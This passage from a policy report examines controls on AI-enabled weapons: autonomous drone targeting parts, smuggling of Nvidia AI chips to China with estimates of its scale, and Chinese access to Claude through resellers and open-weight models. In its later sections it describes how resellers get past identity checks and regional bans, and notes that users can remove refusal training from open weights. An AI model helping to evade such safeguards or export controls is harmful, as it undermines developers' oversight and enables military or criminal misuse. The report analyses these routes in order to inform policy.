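However, people had chosen the petrol station, and the software chose only what to hit there. A drone expert at a Ukrainian aviation institute described the weapon to Kramer as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". The V2U's software seems to decide more than this weapon's did.

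Following a target also takes less computing power than choosing one. The first Molniyas reportedly cost about 300 dollars each, guidance included. A Jetson alone costs a few hundred dollars, so the Molniya's guidance must originally have run on something much cheaper. Restricting small AI computers would therefore do little about drones that only follow targets, which are already common. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniyas of one type in September 2025. Drones that choose their own targets seem to be much rarer. Activists say that these have appeared in a few conflict zones but that no army has deployed them widely, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, United States, 2026).

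### The parts and where they come from

Every targeting system needs a computer, a camera and a vision model, which is a program trained to recognise objects in images. The system's makers also need example images to train the model and somewhere to test the result. Most of this is free or sold openly.

| Part | How a buyer gets it |
| --- | --- |
| Small computer | On sale as a civilian product |
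| Camera | On sale as a civilian product |
| Basic vision model | Free to download |
| Training images | Partly free, but armies hold the best combat footage |
| Testing | Rarely on sale, and needs a firing range or a war |
| Finished module | From defence companies, as military equipment |
| Complete attack drone | On sale as a weapon, sometimes under a civilian label |

CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers in Ukraine, reports that developers there choose to build on open-source vision software because it is quick and cheap, and nobody wants to spend much on a drone that will fly once. They train small models on small sets of images, so that inexpensive chips can run them and engineers can update them often. Some of the images come from social media and some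 from the companies' own work at the front. The defence ministry also picks out useful footage from its much larger collection and lets companies train on it in a protected environment. Developers have to keep updating the models because the Russians change their camouflage and decoys.

The companies then sell the result as a module that fits small drones, long-range drones or gun turrets on ground vehicles. CSIS reports that drones that fly the last stretch themselves hit their targets 70 to 80% of the time, against 10 to 20% for manually controlled drones, and that one or two drones now do a job that used to take eight or nine. These figures came from people with an interest in selling the modules or defending a programme. In 2024 the Ukrainian army began buying 10,000 drones with AI, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million that Ukraine built that year. That is a small order for technology reported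 to make each drone several times as useful, although it was a first purchase and the modules were new.

Civilian software can also move into weapons. A Russian operator of the Lancet, an attack drone that costs around 50,000 dollars, told an interviewer about a feature called "Ira" that takes over for the final approach. Bondar could not find that name in military sources but found a very similar one, IRRA, for software that the same manufacturer sells for inspecting pipelines and spotting fires. She infers that both run on the same software. Her evidence is only one interview and a similar name, but the inference is plausible because detecting a hot spot on a pipeline is much the same problem as detecting a vehicle in a field.

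### What 705 recovered components can show

Ukrainian military intelligence publishes a database of foreign parts from Russian weapons. In January 2026, it listed more than 5,350 electronic components. Bondar selected the 705 that were found in drones and were of the kinds that onboard AI needs. The last row of the table combines her three shares.

| Kind of component | Number | Share from companies based in the US |
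| --- | --- | --- |
| Processors | 465 | 57% |
| Memory | 122 | 69% |
| Sensors | 118 | 38% |
| All | 705 | 56% |

Chinese companies made less than 9% of the total, but this doesn't show that China plays a small part in supplying these components. Bondar went by the location of the manufacturer's headquarters, so an American chip that a Chinese trader sells to Russia counts as American in her figures. It usually counts as Chinese in the trade figures, in which China supplies around three-quarters or more of the priority goods that Russia imports.

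The American share would also still be 56% if the controls had halved Russia's supply from every country. Counts of the parts found over time might show such a fall, but only if Ukraine recovered and examined drones in the same way throughout. The database may also list each type of part only once per weapon model, which would give a drone that Russia builds by the thousand the same weight as one it tried a few times.

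A component also does not prove that a drone had AI on board. Bondar included every processor that could in theory run AI software, and warns that open sources cannot show what the parts did in practice. Many probably did routine work. Companies based in Switzerland made over a fifth of the processors, and the country's largest chip maker is best known for simple controllers in cars and household appliances. The sensors include instruments that keep drones level in flight, with or without AI.

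Finding a single Jetson can be more informative, because the Jetson is a computer designed to run AI models and a builder would have no reason to buy one just to keep a drone level. Ukrainian examiners have found Jetsons in the V2U, a Shahed attack drone and a Russian reconnaissance drone. Each find shows that somebody in Russia had obtained a Jetson and thought it worth putting into a drone.

### Attack drones on sale as crop sprayers

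A buyer who cannot build a system can look for a finished one. Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, examined drones that Chinese suppliers were offering on Alibaba. The public listings described aircraft for spraying pesticide or surveying land. Private catalogues the ABC obtained described the same aircraft as weapons capable of "autonomous locking of targets (people, building, vehicles, ships, etc.)", according to Small Wars Journal's *Alibaba Sellers Offer Shahed Drone Copies for Russia Delivery* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that one supplier's catalogue had five kinds of "suicide attack drones".

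A seller confirmed to The Jerusalem Post that a "model plane" was a working copy of the Shahed, and that buyers could arm it and have it delivered to Russia. The newspaper found four such listings, priced from about 6,000 dollars to over 40,000.

These investigations show what sellers advertised, but not what the drones could do or how many they sold. Nobody seems to have tested the guidance. The word "locking" also suggests software like the Molniya's, which follows a target after a person has picked it. If so, the suppliers were openly selling a capability that Russia already had in large numbers, though it would be new to many armed groups.

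Alibaba bans the sale of military weapons, but a platform that judges goods by their descriptions will mostly catch sellers who describe them honestly. Alibaba had removed earlier listings that openly called the products "cruise missiles", and it removed others after journalists pointed them out. The seller who offered delivery to Russia was still trading when the Jerusalem Post published its report, because the listing was for a hobby product.

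### Which rules apply

China's controls matter most for complete small drones. According to Small Wars Journal, China's restrictions on drone exports took effect in September 2025. Some must be older, because CSIS, writing about events up to late 2024, mentions a Chinese ban on selling Ukraine key drone parts and microelectronics. That ban pushed Ukrainian companies to develop more of their own technology, and Ukraine still built nearly 2 million drones in 2024. How many it would have built without the ban is unknown.

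Sellers told the journalists that the controls were easy to avoid if the goods passed as commercial. One said that what customers did with a product "has nothing to do with us". Williams's *Alibaba drone listings expose a combat-drone grey market* treats this as grey-market trade, but a seller who gives customs a false description to avoid a licence is probably trading on the black market.

China's enforcement towards Russia looks weak. In November 2026 The Insider's *Chinese firm markets AI-guided interceptor drones and long-range fiber-optic systems* (2026) reported that a Chinese company was advertising AI-guided interceptor drones to the Russian military. The company's representatives had attended a naval exhibition in Russia that year. The Insider considers the company's links to Chinese state institutions at odds with Beijing's public position on the war.

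Western export controls cover the computer better than the software. Nvidia does not sell the Jetson in Russia, but it describes the product as a consumer-grade device for "students, developers and startups" and told the New York Times that resellers offer it widely. Export controls generally exempt software that anyone can download, so a free vision model generally needs no export licence. The missile rules that long kept the United States from selling large armed drones also do little here, because the Molniya and the V2U are much too small and short-ranged for the rules' strictest category.

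No international rule deals specifically with autonomous targeting. The states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 members, met in Geneva for a week in November 2026 to discuss one. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiating limits on machines that kill without human control. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so its members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and left open whether it would be binding.

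That promise does not restrict sales. A later accord might, but Russia would have to agree to the text, and the evidence of using such weapons is stronger against Russia than against any other country. States that want a sales ban sooner would have to impose it themselves, through national export controls or a smaller agreement outside the UN.

### What a sales ban would remove

A ban would have the most effect on finished modules, because they come from a limited number of defence companies and groups without engineers need them most. Ukraine has begun to classify modules as separate items of military equipment, with standards aligned to NATO's. It is doing this to speed up buying, but licensing officers in other countries could use the same categories to specify what exporters may not sell.

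Raising the price of modules would not be enough, however; a ban has to make them hard to find at any price. At the end of CSIS's reported ranges least favorable to the module, one drone in five hits its target without it and seven in ten do with it. Suppose a drone costs 500 dollars (an invented figure). Without modules, each hit takes five drones and costs 2,500 dollars. With them, each hit takes about 1.43 drones, so the buyer comes out ahead as long as a drone and module together cost less than 1,750 dollars (2,500 ÷ 1.43). That makes the module worth up to 1,250 dollars, or two and a half times the price of the drone. If a module would normally sell for a few hundred dollars, a ban that doubled its price would put off very few buyers.

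A ban could do least about the small computer. The export controls on Russia offer a rough test, because for most of the war Ukraine could lawfully buy Western computers and Russia could not. According to CSIS, neither side had truly autonomous weapons on the battlefield by the end of 2024. Less than a year later, Russia was flying V2U drones with no modem, and Ukraine had tested self-targeting systems by July 2026. The comparison is imperfect because Ukrainian forces have preferred to have a person decide whether to attack, but it makes it unlikely that the controls put Russia years behind.

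The controls probably hurt some Russian companies much more than others. Kronshtadt, a maker of large drones, advertised swarms and AI assistance for years, but there is no public evidence that its swarms ever flew in combat. By August 2025 industry observers thought it was heading for bankruptcy. Bondar lists sanctions among the causes, along with debt, the loss of an investor and dependence on state contracts. The Molniya's designers chose common civilian parts partly because sanctions on them are hard to enforce. A ban on components can therefore eliminate an elaborate weapon without stopping a simpler one that may be more useful.

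A ban could keep vision models trained on combat footage in few hands, because few organisations have the footage. But the model is a file, and an army that sends it out in a drone risks letting the enemy copy it. If one drone in a hundred came down intact with a readable computer, which is an invented figure, the chance that the enemy had a copy after 300 launches would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Some of the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia came down intact, and Ukrainian examiners read their unencrypted files. Ukrainian developers encrypt theirs. CSIS reports that an enemy can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, but that strong encryption makes the software much slower to reproduce.

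A leaked model also becomes less useful over time, as spyware does when phones receive updates. Once the other side changes its camouflage or brings in new vehicles, the model has to be retrained on new images, which a barred buyer might be unable to get. This limit protects armies better than civilians, because people and ordinary cars don't change their appearance to fool a camera, and free vision models can generally recognise both already. A ban on selling combat-trained models would therefore barely affect a group that wanted to attack a crowd.

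The remaining part is support, which means help with fitting the system, training its users and keeping the model up to date. Operators need little of it, since CSIS says soldiers can learn to use a drone with autonomous features in half an hour to a day. Builders need far more. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia missed the petrol station, although Russia had by then been recovering from such failures and trying again for at least a year, and could test its weapons on real cities. Bondar credits much of Russia's progress to a network of drone schools that pass lessons between engineers and the front. Kronshtadt markets a system that lets an army retrain recognition software on footage from its own drones.

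A sales ban could cover services such as training and updates, and losing them would hurt an armed group that has no engineers or testing ground. But a friendly government could still provide those services for free along with the drones.

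## AI chips smuggled to China

The chips that train large AI models ought to be easier to control than the small computers in Russian drones. Each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, a developer needs thousands at once, and one American company, Nvidia, designs most of them. The United States has restricted their sale to China since 2022, partly to keep them from the Chinese armed forces. Smugglers have probably still delivered hundreds of thousands of chips, but estimates of the number depend heavily on a guess about how many smugglers get caught.

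### Rules that kept changing

The October 2022 controls limited a chip's total processing power and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a weakened version of its H100 that stayed within the limits, as Allen explained in *Written Testimony* to a US House committee. When the Commerce Department tightened the rules in October 2023, Nvidia released another weakened chip, the H20.

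Chinese companies bought almost 18 billion dollars' worth of H20s before Washington halted the sales in April 2025. Those chips had the combined power of about 220,000 H100s, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by the research institute Epoch AI. That works out at about 80,000 dollars per H100-equivalent. In three large smuggling cases that Epoch AI lists, buyers paid around 50,000 dollars for each H100, servers included. This comparison somewhat understates the H20's value, because the chip runs finished models better than its processing power implies. Even so, smuggled computing power was probably cheaper than legal computing power, which helps explain why people bought it.

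According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, Washington allowed H20 sales again three months after halting them, but Beijing then restricted the imports itself. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved over a billion dollars' worth of AI chips into China during those three months. Epoch AI converts this to about 44,000 H100-equivalents, close to what the H20 had been adding each quarter. Smugglers were already active before the halt, so only some of the smuggled chips replaced lost H20s.

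The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the current terms for the more powerful H200 in January 2026, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for that chip and weaker ones. China may receive at most half as many units of a model as American customers have received. A laboratory in the United States must test samples, and the buyer must screen anyone it allows to use the chips remotely. Washington also collects a 25% tariff on the chips, which pass through the United States on their way to China. Licence applications for anything more powerful still face a presumption of denial.

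A US official told Congress that very few H200s had reached China by July (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Nvidia then sold China 2.4 billion dollars' worth of licensed chips in the quarter that ended in late October. In November it said it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason (AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*). By then Beijing was also holding back imports, and Reuters had reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting its approval. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, because 2.4 billion dollars buys fewer than 100,000 chips at 25,000 dollars each, roughly Nvidia's price for an H100. Nvidia may still have owned most of the chips in Hong Kong, or the reported number may be too high.

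### Counting chips that went missing

Every smuggled chip leaves the lawful supply chain and reaches a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the amount of smuggling separately at each end and combined the results.

For the supply end, it uses 12 cases from indictments and news reports covering 2024 and 2025. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The second figure is larger because many of the chips were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, equivalent to about two and a half H100s. Two cases account for nearly 90% of the total.

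The largest case concerns Supermicro, an American server maker. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the company, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The indictment alleges that most of the servers went to China, but Converge Digest reports that prosecutors gave a figure for only about $510 million worth, which they say arrived between late April and mid-May 2025. The indictment also accuses the defendants of staging inspections that misled compliance staff and US officials. Supermicro is not a defendant. A contractor pleaded guilty in October 2026, while the co-founder denies the charges (Constantin 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The plea is good evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not establish how many servers arrived.

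The other large case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia's inspections found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000. Nobody has shown publicly where the other 50,000 are. They may be in China, or the inspectors may have missed some.

Epoch AI discounts these allegations before scaling them up. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It then assumes that reporting is about 80% accurate overall. Taking the middle of each range gives a rough version of the calculation, in H100-equivalents:

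- Supermicro: 75% of 141,000, or about 106,000
- Megaspeed: 50% of 111,000, or about 55,000
- the other ten cases: about 30,000
- total: 191,000, of which 80% is about 153,000

The last step is to divide 153,000 by the detection rate, the share of smuggling that has come to light. Epoch AI's middle guess for that rate is 25%, which gives about 610,000. Its full model repeatedly draws every input at random from its range and gives a median of about 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

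The table shows the effect of changing only the detection rate. The last column assumes that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from lawful imports and its own factories, based on Epoch AI's statement that nearly 300,000 would be a quarter of that amount.

| Share of smuggling detected | Smuggled through 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Share of China's computing power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1,530,000 | 56% |
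| 25% | 610,000 | 34% |
| 33% | 460,000 | 28% |
| 60% | 255,000 | 18% |
| 80% | 190,000 | 14% |

Changing the detection rate alone from 10% to 80% reproduces almost all of the model's range, so most of the uncertainty comes from that rate. Epoch AI puts the top of its range for the rate at 80% in the main text and 60% in a footnote. Its middle guess draws on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Epoch AI argues that catching a smuggler is more like catching a fraudster than seizing a drug shipment, because one arrest can reveal years of earlier deals. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the rate for chips is anywhere near 25%.

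Using a single detection rate for all cases is also doubtful, because billion-dollar schemes may be more likely to come to light than small ones. If investigators had already found every scheme as large as the top two, and a quarter of the rest, the total would be only about 225,000. But other large schemes could still be hidden. Prosecutors say the Supermicro scheme began around October 2023, and the charges came more than two years later. The estimate would also rise without any increase in smuggling if reporters got better at finding cases and the analyst didn't adjust the detection rate.

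### Counting resellers

Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal in China, so resellers in this grey market can advertise. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to stock the chips. Epoch AI used a range of 38 to 150 resellers for 2024 and a wider range for 2025.

Epoch AI multiplies the number of resellers by the number of chips each one sells, which is far less certain. Its range for sales per reseller is about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, with a higher ceiling for the months of the H20 halt. The middle values are about 75 resellers selling 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 a year. A few very large sellers would raise the average, perhaps to 2,700, and the total to about 200,000. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such resellers and scales up the total to include the rest. Its median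 estimate for the whole period is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Combining the two ends gives a median of 660,000 and a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the median, smugglers supplied roughly a third of China's computing power. The model averages random draws from each end, and an occasional very high draw lifts the average, so the combined median is closer to the higher of the two estimates even though the supply end gets more weight. Averaging also narrows the range, which is justified only if the two ends are wrong for different reasons, but they rely on some of the same news reports.

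### Three estimates that share their sources

The American think tank CNAS estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It modelled two routes: shell companies that re-export small orders, and cloud companies set up as fronts for large ones. As a check, CNAS found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. Sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and likely unreliable.

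The analyst Aqib Zakaria, writing for the newsletter ChinaTalk, then estimated the traffic for 2025. Epoch AI set the figures side by side, in H100-equivalents:

| Year | CNAS or ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 |
| 2025 | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |
| Both years | 452,000 | 663,000 |

These are medians, so the yearly figures don't add up exactly to the totals. The estimates differ more in the types of chips than in the number. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, while ChinaTalk assumed more of the older H100s.

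The three estimates are far from independent, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. ChinaTalk's starts from the CNAS figure for 2024. The resale half of Epoch AI's model takes its range for the number of resellers in 2024, and most of its figures for sales per reseller, from CNAS. Zakaria and the two CNAS modellers also commented on Epoch AI's draft. Later evidence, mainly the Supermicro indictment and the Megaspeed shortfall, is more useful and points to a higher total.

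### Small orders

Procurement records tend to reveal smaller schemes than indictments do. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth 1.7 million dollars, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments rerouted through other Asian countries between 2023 and 2025, worth about 13.4 million dollars. Together these are worth well under 1% of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case. C4ADS says its count is almost certainly too low, because it includes only chips named in the documents.

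Most of the universities and institutes had ties to the Chinese government and the arms industry. Costello (2026), of the data company WireScreen, reviewed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and found that the armed forces kept acquiring restricted chips for years after the controls began. The controls did cause friction and shortages. Some orders were tiny. Reuters found that an air force medical university had advertised for eight H200s to train a medical model. Export controls are unlikely to prevent such small purchases in a country with hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips.

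### Nvidia's position

For years Nvidia played down the problem. When prosecutors announced another smuggling case shortly after the Supermicro one, Nvidia told CRN that the indictments showed "our due diligence process works well", because the would-be smugglers had received no chips from the company (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). That describes only failed attempts, whereas the servers in the Supermicro case came from a manufacturer that had bought its chips lawfully.

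On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling. Huang denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips or broken the controls. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and that the Justice Department was also investigating. If Megaspeed sent nothing to China, the rough estimate at a 25% detection rate would fall from about 610,000 to about 430,000.

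### What China would have bought

Epoch AI's figure of a third is the share of China's computing power that smugglers supplied. Leakage is a different figure, the share of the banned supply that got through, and it depends on how many barred chips Chinese companies would have bought if the sales had been lawful, which nobody knows. If they would have bought 2 million H100-equivalents through 2025, leakage is 33%, and if 5 million, it is 13%. Either is possible. Epoch AI puts the smuggled chips at about 3% of the world's stock, which implies a stock of about 22 million, so purchases of 2 million or 5 million would have been 9% or 23% of it.

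The three estimates also leave out remote use, in which a Chinese company rents time on chips in another country, because no chip enters China. This was generally lawful through 2025, and Reuters found Chinese institutions increasingly renting time on servers with banned chips. Senator Tim Scott cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand when he opened the hearing recorded in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). The H200 licences also seem to have relied on remote use, since *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

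In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote use of AI chips. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence for chips they know will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Remote use should be easier to police than smuggling, because a data centre can cut off a customer at any time, whereas a chip that has reached China keeps working.

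### How much the controls still bind

Prices suggest that the controls have made chips scarcer. Smuggled servers have resold for about 1.3 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. If the price elasticity of demand is 1, markups of that size would cut purchases by 23% to 50%. Chinese companies probably would not pay that much if they could easily get enough computing power elsewhere. CNAS found that only two of 22 notable models developed in China by 2025 had used Chinese chips for training, so domestic chips were not yet a full substitute. The chips that could legally be sold to China were also weaker, and Chinese customers had to wait about two years longer than others for the H200.

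However, smugglers were moving B200s by April 2025, within months of the chip's release, so the controls barely delayed the newest models. CNAS also cites a Financial Times report from September 2024 that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which suggests China did not face a severe shortage. Chinese developers can also get by with fewer chips through methods such as distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Huang argues that leaving the market to Chinese rivals does the United States a disservice, and James reports that Chinese chips are gaining ground in China.

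The controls have probably cut the total amount of computing power in China substantially, though remote use of chips abroad has offset some of that. They have done much less to keep particular institutions from getting any computing power. The evidence from 2026 is harder to interpret because the Chinese government has been turning away chips that the US government was willing to license. A Chinese company without H200s may now lack them because of American controls, Chinese controls, or both.

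## Access to highly capable AI models

A Chinese company that cannot get enough advanced chips can still use a model that runs on someone else's chips. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, sells hosted access, meaning customers send requests over the internet while Anthropic keeps the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training. OpenAI and Google sell their strongest models the same way. The seller can refuse a customer or cut one off at any time, so hosted access should be easier to withhold than a rifle or a chip.

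Barred users have four other routes, however, and a ban on selling hosted access affects each one differently.

| Route | What the user gets | What the ban does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hosted access from the developer | The newest model on sale, with the developer's safeguards | Closes the route directly |
| Resold access | The same model, or a cheaper one under its name | Breaks the seller's terms, but the seller has to find the accounts |
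| Open-weight equivalent | A somewhat older capability, with safeguards the user can remove | Nothing |
| Distillation | The user's own model, trained on the stronger model's outputs | Makes the outputs harder to collect |
| Theft of the parameters | The model itself, with safeguards the thief can remove | Nothing |

Theft would do the most damage, because the thief gets the newest model and the developer cannot cut off the thief's access. The risk of theft depends on how many organisations hold a copy of the model and how well they guard it. Customers who use a hosted model never hold a copy, so refusing some of them does not make theft less likely.

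### Anthropic's ban and the resellers

Anthropic's terms barred use from some regions, including China, but Chinese companies kept signing up through subsidiaries abroad. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extended the ban to any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region, wherever it operates. Anthropic argued that China can compel its companies to share data or help its intelligence services, and that these companies could use Claude's outputs to build competing models. In April 2026, Anthropic also began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie.

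Claude remained easy to get in China. Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes a large market of resellers that Chinese developers call "transfer stations". A reseller runs a server outside China that forwards customers' requests to Anthropic as if they were its own and returns the answers. Other businesses supply the resellers with accounts and ways to get past the identity checks, sometimes by recruiting people in poorer countries to complete them. The customers are programmers, students, companies and smaller resellers. Hardly anyone runs the whole operation, so if Anthropic closes a batch of accounts, the other businesses keep working and replacements can be running within hours.

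This trade is part grey market and part black market. Chinese law forbids unregistered AI services, but the authorities mostly leave small ones alone. Buying accounts with stolen cards is illegal everywhere.

Nobody has measured the size of the market. Qian cites an Anthropic report that a single network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts, and a White House memo that mentioned tens of thousands. Both concern Chinese laboratories accused of copying American models, and Qian argues that ordinary users are a much larger group. Singapore had the world's highest use of Claude per person in April 2026. Qian hints that this is partly due to Chinese demand, but Singapore is rich and has many technology companies, so it might have ranked first anyway.

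According to *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*, an Anthropic spokesperson said that the company uses several evolving detection systems, including identity checks, and works to disrupt the resellers' networks. Qian found that every new check had led to a new business for evading it. The resellers kept up, but we can't tell whether the number of users in China fell without a count of users before and after each check.

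### Why the resold product costs less

Buyers barred from a product normally pay more for it, as Russia does for ball bearings and Chinese companies do for smuggled servers. But resold access to Claude costs 70 to 90% less than Anthropic's official price.

The main reason is that a smuggler has to buy the goods, but these resellers often get access for far less than the list price, or for nothing. They exploit free trials, discounts and flat-rate plans meant for one customer, and some use stolen payment cards. Anthropic or the cardholder bears the loss. Qian could not establish how much of the supply is stolen. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) notes that some buyers want to get around regional restrictions, while others want a low price. The discount therefore does not depend on the ban, although the ban brings the resellers many customers.

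Some resellers also cheat by answering with a weaker model than the one the customer paid for, such as Anthropic's best. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* reports that an audit of 17 such services by CISPA, a German computer security institute, found widespread substitution. Access sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test where the real model scored nearly 84%. Resold access can still be a good deal despite substitution. If a reseller charges 10% of the official price and half the answers are genuine, each genuine answer costs 20% of the official price, though the customer can't tell which answers are genuine.

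The third source of income may be the customers' own data. Everything a customer sends, including code and internal documents, passes through the reseller's server. Several Chinese developers told Qian that the fee only attracts customers and that the profit comes from the records. Collections of Claude's outputs with no clear origin circulate online, but whether resellers systematically sell their records, and to whom, remains unverified.

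Price is therefore a poor measure of the ban's effect. At a demand elasticity of 0.5, a customer who gets a 90% discount would use about three times as much as at the official price, so some Chinese programmers may be using Claude more than they would if Anthropic sold to them. The ban instead gives customers lower quality and less secrecy, which matters more to some than to others. A student loses little by sending homework through an anonymous middleman, but a missile designer who sent drawings that way would risk exposing them. The ban probably does more to stop the military and intelligence users whom Anthropic says it worries about than the ordinary users who make up most of the market.

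Qian also worries that a terrorist could use the same route. Anthropic would see only the reseller, and a banned user could come back through another account. Anthropic's safeguards would still check each request, but a user who spread a dangerous project over many accounts would be harder to notice.

### The open-weight lag

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Anthropic's ban doesn't cover open-weight models from other companies, so it can delay access for at most roughly as long as those models take to catch up.

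In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones on average, using an index that combines scores from many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. It counted the time since that date as the day's gap, then averaged the gaps.

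The estimated gap depends a lot on when an open-weight model counts as having caught up. Because test scores are noisy, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the results. It treated an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations, a lenient standard. If it had to score higher outright, the average gap would be six months.

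The strict and generous tests differ on Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026. It scored about 152 on the index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored about 153, so by the strict test Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release. But the margins of error overlap widely, so by the generous test it probably counts as level with Gemini 3 Pro.

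The gap also grows each day until the next open-weight release cuts it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its parameters became public on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on that date.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate of a four-month lag may be too low. First, open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. Second, the leading companies do not always release their best models. If, hypothetically, a company finished a model three months before releasing it, an open-weight model four months behind the public models would be seven months behind the company's best model.

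Which figure to use depends on the ban. If Anthropic sells a model to everyone except Chinese companies, the ban delays those companies only from the model's public release until the release of an open-weight equivalent, because nobody outside Anthropic could have bought the model earlier. If a developer keeps a model from nearly everyone, the longer figure applies.

### Hacking ability

General test scores are weak evidence of whether a model is dangerous. Hacking is the military capability that researchers have tracked best, and the gap between open-weight and closed models seems larger there than on general tests. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the closed models.

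Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found in July that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used two kinds of test. On 70 separate tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones that need an expert, Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. The other tests were simulated networks that a model had to attack step by step without help. In one of these, a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI regards the simulation result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than tasks.

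The two estimates do not show that the gap grew between July and October, since they used different tests and models. AISI had also warned that its result could not predict whether open-weight models would soon match the large jump that two closed models made in April 2026.

A barred buyer who waits for an open model gets some advantages in return. On tasks that both models could solve every time, the closed model Claude Opus 4.6 cost about 15 dollars per task, and the open model GLM-5.2 cost about 6. Safeguards hardly interfered with AISI's tests. A developer can monitor use and ban users on its own servers but not on other people's computers, and a user who has the parameters can often undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. The developer also can't recall copies, so a ban imposed after the release would come too late, as a ban on PGP would have once the program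 was abroad.

### Claude Mythos Preview

One of those two closed models was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which most customers could not buy. Anthropic described it as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Under Project Glasswing, the company gave the model only to chosen organisations that would use it to find and repair flaws in important software. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

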